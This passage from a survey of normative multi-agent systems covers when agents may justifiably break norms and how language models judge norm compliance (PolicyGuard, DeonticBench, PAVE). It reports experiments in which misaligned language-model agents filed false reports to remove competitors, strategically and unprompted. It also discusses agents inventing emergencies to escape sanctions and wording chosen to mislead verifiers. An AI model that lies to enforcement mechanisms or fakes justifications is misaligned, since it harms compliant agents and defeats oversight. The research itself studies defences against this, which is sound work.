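An agent also has to decide whether to disobey in the first place. For this, Slavkovik and colleagues adapt a model by the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which the agent compares its options in pairs. Each reason for choosing A over B has two weights. The justifying weight measures how strongly it supports A, and the requiring weight measures how strongly it counts against B. Here are the weights for an activist choosing between open protest and obeying the platform's rule:

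| Reason | Supports | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Pressure for reform | Protest | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stand | Protest | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding a ban | Obeying | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | Obeying | 2 | 1 |

Protest is acceptable if the justifying weight for it is at least as great as the requiring weight against it. The totals are 8 and 3, so protest is acceptable. It is required if the requiring weight against obeying exceeds the justifying weight for obeying. These totals are 5 and 4, so the activist should protest. Open protest also beats posting the pictures covertly, by 6 to 4 and 4 to 3. If several options had been acceptable, a third weight would have ranked them.

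Protesting is required by a margin of only one point. If avoiding a ban had a justifying weight of 3, the second comparison would be 5 against 5, and obeying would also be acceptable. Slavkovik and colleagues chose the weights for illustration and give no method for finding them.

### Violating a norm for the sake of its values

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, had already proposed that such reasons can come from the values that norms serve. In one of their examples, bollards keep vehicles out of a park to protect the people in it. When someone there has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance. An agent that knows the rule's purpose can recognise that following the rule would defeat it in this case.

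Values can also determine how to break a norm. British drivers must keep to the left, which serves safety and progress. Suppose a parked car blocks the lane:

- Driving on causes a collision, which is bad for both values.
- Stopping is safe but sacrifices progress.
- Moving to the right preserves progress, but risks a head-on collision if another car is coming.
- Driving on the pavement preserves progress but endangers pedestrians.

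Most drivers will stop if a car is coming. If the road is clear, moving to the right is better than either obeying the law or breaking it by using the pavement.

A driver who ranks progress above safety could use the same reasoning to justify recklessness. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore require agents to have an acceptable ranking of values, which designers could infer from court decisions or fables. More than one ranking may be acceptable, so two reasonable observers can disagree about a violation. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), for example, Alice's phone rings during a meeting because a relative is calling urgently. A colleague's agent that ranks urgent calls above quiet meetings accepts this explanation, while one with the opposite ranking sanctions her.

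Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that values can justify a violation. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), argue that an agent can have a duty to violate a norm when following it would lead directly to a bad outcome. The duty does not apply if the agent could not foresee the harm or if the link between the norm and the harm is too tenuous. They draw their evidence from case law. In California, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a fellow student, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The psychiatrist had warned the campus police but not Tarasoff or her parents. The state's supreme court allowed the parents to sue and did not accept confidentiality as a defence.

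The procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues would not detect a failure of this kind. A psychiatrist who keeps a secret, or a taxi that stays at 50 km/h while its passenger dies, has broken no norm, so the procedure would classify the case as obedience. It would detect such failures only if N included a separate duty to warn or to rescue.

Singh and Singh also set a more demanding test for reasons. When a car says it crossed into the wrong lane to avoid a collision, they ask whether a collision was really imminent, whether the car believed it was, and whether crossing was wise given the traffic. Slavkovik and colleagues' validity check mainly addresses the first question, so the enforcement policy would have to address the third. The two accounts also differ on sanctions. The activist counts the expected ban as a reason to obey, whereas Singh and Singh hold that the legitimacy of a violation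 should determine the sanction, not the other way round.

### Reasons an agent can fake

The classifier relies heavily on the reasons agents declare. It accepts a reason unless reliable evidence contradicts it, so a taxi in a hurry can avoid the fine by inventing a passenger with chest pains if nobody can check. A troll can call its speeding a protest against speed limits and offer to pay. It still receives the same sanction, but its protest is also considered when the norms are reviewed.

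Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, let the other agents judge the reasons. In their simulated pandemic, an agent without a mask might tell a colleague that there is no risk of infection. The colleague adds this to its own beliefs and accepts the reason if it would then have made the same choice. Reasons tailored to both agents' values resolved more conflicts and revealed less private information, but the method has the same weakness, because a false statement about the risk would persuade the colleague just as well. This danger is real, since Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language models filed false reports against competitors without having been trained or told to do so.

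### The missing experiment

Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their design, arguing that a toy system for a narrow domain would reveal no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis. An experiment in *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) suggests otherwise. It placed language-model agents in a simulated town with traffic rules. Before breaking a rule, an agent scores whether doing so is necessary, proportionate and without a lawful alternative. If the score is below the agent's threshold, the agent must comply. The table gives results for GPT-4o, now an old model, with and without this threshold, and for ordinary agents that lack the procedure entirely.

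| | PAVE | No threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke rules unrelated to the emergency | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed a traffic officer during a fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied jaywalkers when late for a meeting | 4% | 39% | 58% |

When a café caught fire and no officer was present, PAVE agents broke traffic rules to escape at 81% of opportunities, compared with 12% for ordinary agents. The ordinary agents' memory system rated events by how socially unusual they were, so a fire scored about as low as a red light, and some agents queued at the crossing during the fire. Conceptual analysis could easily have missed this fault. But the experiment tests how agents decide, not whether an institution can classify their violations, and the agents had no incentive to lie about the fire.

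Yehia and colleagues count obeying the officer as a success even when the agent's own score favoured leaving, which assumes that the officer is right. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge a similar assumption in their design, which treats the institution as infallible. The institution can reclassify a case if new evidence turns up, but agents cannot contest a verdict or demand a review. A taxi wrongly fined because it could not prove an emergency can be cleared only if the institution discovers the mistake.

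## Language models as judges of norm compliance

In most of the systems described so far, a programmer wrote the norms as formulas and supplied labels stating which facts were true. A large language model can read norms and situations in ordinary language. Given the norm that children must be supervised in the workshop and an account of an afternoon at home, it can judge whether someone left a child alone in the workshop, even if nobody has defined "supervised". But the model generates its verdict as text and does not derive it from the norms. The theorem prover that supervised Pac-Man logged the rules it applied. A language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong verdict, and can give a different verdict when asked again.

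### Early tests on household stories

*Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 80 computer-generated stories about a family of four. Each story lists 6 to 30 events, such as someone entering the study or moving a tomato to a crate. The models had to decide whether the family had violated each of ten norms. Three people judged every story, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

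| Model | Accuracy | Prohibitions | Obligations | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 58% | 69% | 48% | 81% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 81% | 87% | 74% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4 | 86% | 90% | 83% | 51% | 4% |

ChatGPT-4's accuracy was 86%, but a monitor that never reported a violation would have been right about 79% of the time, because the model's error rates imply that people found a violation in only about a fifth of the 800 judgments. Some of the violations ChatGPT-4 missed may be cases where it answered "cannot be determined". It often gave this answer, which the researchers counted as "no violation" because the human judges never chose it.

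He and colleagues suggest that the models did better on prohibitions because prohibitions are more common in their training data. Another possible reason is that, as with the partly observed robots, the only sign of a broken obligation is often something missing from the record. ChatGPT-4 did worst on the norm that fruit and vegetables belong in the refrigerator (63%) and the norm that whoever is closest to a ringing phone must answer it (70%). To apply the second norm, the model had to track where everyone was without a floor plan.

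The researchers also had to specify in the prompt who was related to whom, where everyone was at the start, and that nobody else was in the house. They told the models to assume that any event not mentioned did not happen. The contract monitor has this assumption built into its program, but a language model may not follow the instruction.

### Norms in text and in pictures

A robot would have to judge what it sees as well as what it reads. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories and a four-panel comic strip of each. The stories cover five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, queuing, punctuality, and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm has six stories. In two of them someone follows the norm, with or without being praised. In the other four someone breaks it and is met with silence,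 gentle advice, a scolding, or a scolding that also targets bystanders who failed to object. The models answered eight questions per story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it.

On average, the models answered 95% of questions correctly for text and 84% for pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 99% and 93%, and LLaMa-4 Maverick did worst, with 92% and 77%. These are older models, so the gap between text and pictures may have narrowed since.

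Median accuracy was lowest, at 75%, for stories in which bystanders were scolded for staying silent, compared with 96% for ordinary violations and 91% for stories in which people followed the norm. The bystander stories involve a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise the original violation, the person who objected to it, and the people who should have objected but did not. A monitor that checks other monitors, as Modgil and colleagues proposed for contracts, would need this kind of reasoning.

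The high scores for text come with two qualifications. First, GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew the comics, although it also came first in a small test with another program's pictures. Second, a model that has read about littering many times hardly needs to infer the norm from the story. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents had to infer invented norms that governed who could take part in a debate. Ordinary language-model agents failed to learn these norms even when learning them would have made their answers more accurate. They also copied other participants' irrelevant habits along with the enforced rules, even when copying carried a penalty. With a language-model judge, people may therefore not have to write norms as formulas, but someone still has to state unfamiliar ones.

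### Splitting a legal judgment among four agents

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh (2025), in *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning*, tried to improve compliance verdicts by dividing the work among agents. Their system checks planned uses of personal data against Article 16 of Japan's data protection law, which forbids a business to use personal data beyond its stated purpose without consent. Exceptions include protecting someone's life when consent is hard to obtain.

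Three agents examine each planned action. One interprets the law, one considers whether the action is reasonably necessary for the business purpose, and one assesses privacy risks and unusual circumstances. A fourth agent reads their analyses, gives more weight to the more confident ones, and decides. All four agents and the single-agent baseline use GPT-3.5-turbo. Each category in the table contains 50 cases.

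| Type of case | Single agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly within the stated purpose | 16% | 90% |
| Clear violation | 100% | 100% |
| Beyond the purpose, with consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All cases | 51% | 72% |

The single agent found every clear violation because it objected to almost everything, including 42 of the 50 clearly lawful uses. Dividing the work mostly corrected this bias. Of the 42 additional correct verdicts, 37 came from the clearly lawful cases.

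Consent lifts the ban, so the cases with consent test whether the system can recognise a defeated norm. The four agents wrongly objected to 21 of these 50 lawful uses. Jiminy and π-NoCCHIO settle exceptions by a fixed procedure, whereas the coordinating agent in this system has the relevant analysis but no procedure that forces it to apply the exception.

The experiment also does not show that specialisation caused the improvement. The four agents took 9.3 seconds per case, compared with 1.4 seconds for the single agent, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether one general-purpose agent would do as well if it could analyse each case several times.

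### Agents that report and remove each other

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the agents subject to the norms also report violations, and some of them file false reports. The experiment shows how much damage the false reports do and what limits it.

Agents compete in one of three settings, where they market products on social media, run rival chatbot services, or fish in the same lake. They receive norms in ordinary language, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and can report anyone who breaks them. Under the simplest mechanism, a single report removes the accused agent, which then earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

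Half the agents are good and half are bad. Some of the bad agents are models that the researchers fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which relates to marketing or fishing. Others are ordinary models with prompts that range from "win at all costs" to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system.

The fine-tuned bad agents broke more norms than the good ones, although their instructions told them to comply. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic, because a marketer gains from removing any rival, while a fishing agent gains most from removing whoever is taking too many fish. Agents with the "win at all costs" prompt were not selective in this way, and their false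 reports removed most competitors from the lake within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others:

- *Checked.* A small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's reasons, and removes the accused only if it finds a clear violation.
- *Backfire.* This adds a penalty to Checked, because a reporter whose report fails the check is removed.
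- *RepVote.* Each agent has a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the check takes place only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to back it up.
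- *EscRepVote.* This replaces f with a penalty that grows with each false report. The first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on.

The growing penalty in EscRepVote is meant to stop agents from offsetting false reports with true ones. An agent with ten true and ten false reports has a reputation of 12/23, or 0.52, under RepVote, but 12/178, or 0.07, under EscRepVote with k = 3.

The scores below measure how well each mechanism removed violators while sparing compliant agents. Higher is better, and removing agents at random would score 1. "Told" means the bad agents had explicit instructions to misuse reports.

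| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told | Fishing, fine-tuned | Fishing, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

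Backfire works best against agents that lie constantly, because each lie can get the liar removed. But it also removes good agents for honest mistakes, and it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, so it is the safer choice for a designer who does not know what kind of misconduct to expect.

In the token scheme of Alechina and colleagues, others could verify the evidence for a violation with negligible effort. Here every check requires a call to a model, which can be wrong. The experiment also treats another language model's judgments as ground truth. When Ye and Steinhardt compared this judge with a stronger model, the two agreed on 81–89% of agents, and the weaker judge tended to miss violations. The scores measure only which agents a mechanism removed, not whether the threat of removal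 made the others behave better.

### Translating norms and leaving the verdict to a solver

A language model can also translate between ordinary language and formal norms while a symbolic program judges compliance. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for teams of programmers and software agents. If a team leader promises to review some code within 24 hours, a language model turns the promise into a formal commitment. A normative reasoner in each agent then checks the agent's goals, its plans and finally its actions. For example, an agent would reject a plan that writes passwords into the code. The paper presents a design without results and leaves reasoning about norms across several agents to future work.

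*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) distinguishes two existing approaches. In policy-as-prompt, a model reads the policy and gives the verdict. In policy-as-code, a program that encodes the policy gives it. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compare the two on confidentiality agreements, which a company checks against its own list of acceptable terms. Their system, PolicyGuard, works as follows:

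1. A language model rewrites each guideline as a rule that describes when a contract fails to comply.
2. It translates the rule into a logical formula made up of simple statements, and writes a yes-or-no question for each statement.
3. The system tests each rule on an invented clause that breaks it. If the rule misses the breach, a language model repairs the formula or the questions.
4. For each new contract, a language model answers the questions from the relevant clauses and cites its evidence.
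5. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the answers into a verdict.

A contract breaches one rule if it treats spoken information as confidential without requiring written confirmation. The model answers only whether the contract covers spoken information and whether it requires written confirmation. Z3 determines compliance from these answers and reports a breach if the first is yes and the second is no.

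The test checked each of five real contracts against 95 guidelines, for a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal staff supplied or verified the correct answers. Both methods used GPT-4.1, and the figures are averages over the contracts.

| | Model decides | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| Reported breaches that were real | 31% | 68% |
| Real breaches found | 68% | 81% |
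| Correct in all ten repeated runs | 69.1% | 92.1% |

The model on its own was less accurate than approving every clause, which would have been right 86.5% of the time. PolicyGuard was more accurate than both, but about a third of its alarms were false and it missed about a fifth of the breaches.

Part of the improvement comes from the rewritten rules. When Malik and colleagues gave the model these rules along with the original guidelines and let it decide, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. The remaining nine points come from asking narrow questions and combining the answers in the Z3 solver, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these two steps. Using a stronger model also narrowed the gap with PolicyGuard. On a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% with the original guidelines, while PolicyGuard reached 87.1% using the older Claude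 Sonnet 4.5.

### When the translation is wrong

PolicyGuard's results do not hold for every kind of rule. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared models' direct answers with those a solver produced by running programs the models wrote in Prolog, a logic programming language. The table below gives GPT-5.1's results on the hardest problems. The first two rows show accuracy in percent, and the others show macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts both possible answers equally.

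| Task | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating income tax | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Calculating baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Checking claims about tax law | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Deciding immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Answering questions on housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The margins of error reach 19 points either way, so the difference for immigration appeals may be due to chance. Neither method is better on every task. A solver helps with arithmetic, but it gives a precise wrong answer if the program encodes the wrong rule. When Dou and colleagues examined problems that three leading models got wrong in every attempt, more than 90% of the errors in housing law came from applying the wrong rule. In the income tax problems, the most common error was recording the facts incorrectly. A practical advantage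 of Prolog is that a faulty program often fails to run, so the system gives no answer and a person can take over the case.

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models translate part of the Australian telephone complaints code into the logic that the Pac-Man supervisor uses. One of the best models, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, produced 45 rules, compared with 52 written by experts. Of the model's rules, 36 fully matched an expert rule, five had the same conclusion as an expert rule but different conditions, and four had no counterpart. The model produced no counterpart for 11 of the expert rules.

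In one faulty translation, four rules permitted a supplier to close a complaint under certain conditions, such as the customer's consent, but no rule forbade closing it otherwise. A supervisor using this translation would therefore never report a supplier for closing a complaint too early.

Some mismatches, however, are differences of interpretation. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced people independently translated the same provisions of copyright law into rules. They agreed on about 3% of their rules, even when rules with the same meaning but different wording counted as a match. After they settled on common terms, they agreed on 26–53%.

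People can also approve a bad translation. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model translated statements of norms into code, and three incorrect translations passed as correct. One was supposed to measure the distance to a satellite, but it used a function that ignores altitude and so gives a distance of zero between a point 400 kilometres up and the ground directly below.

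PolicyGuard's built-in test finds rules that miss a breach, but not rules that wrongly flag acceptable clauses. Another safeguard is to have a second model check whether the original sentence states the rule. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) combines this with fixed checks on the structure of the rules, because the two catch different errors. The second model can't catch a permission or duty that is missing from the translation, since there is no rule for it to check. One structural check for such omissions flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which were real errors. Following up every warning meant rereading about 16% of the sentences, which is far less work than translating them all by hand.

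### How to divide the work

Letting a language model decide whether a norm has been met makes more sense when the norm is vague. Padding can satisfy a formula that checks the length of a lecturer's feedback, whereas a language model can assess what the feedback says. The model can also apply a new norm as soon as someone writes it down, which is useful on a platform whose rules change often.

Nested exceptions are a reason to prefer a solver to a language model. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In all seven errors, it rejected someone who qualified, and it repeated each error in ten further attempts. A prompt that warned it about the problem reduced these errors to four but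 led it to approve 20 people who did not qualify. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed.

Simpson and colleagues regard that silent change as the main problem, because a company that tested the model in March would not know what it was using in April. They prefer to have a model write the rules once, experts test them, and a solver reach every verdict. They work for a company that sells such a system. The system scored perfectly on their 225 cases, but the correct answers came from the same formal rules the solver uses, so the score shows only that the solver follows them. A test on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks, is better evidence. The system was more accurate on those cases than each of three leading models.

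Translating a rule into a formula is also more worthwhile the more often the rule will be used. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Checking a model's translation takes expert time too, but a company that applies the same 95 guidelines to thousands of contracts can reuse the checked translation, and a lawyer who corrects one formula corrects every later verdict that depends on it. In DeonticBench, the model writes a new program for each case and nobody reviews it, so each case risks a new translation error and there is no checked translation to reuse.

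Even with a solver, the verdict still depends on the language model, because the model has to establish the facts. In PolicyGuard, the model's wrong answer about whether a contract covers spoken information leads to a wrong verdict even if the formula is sound. People and agents who know that a model will read their words can also choose them to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt list such attacks on the verifier among the threats their experiments do not cover.
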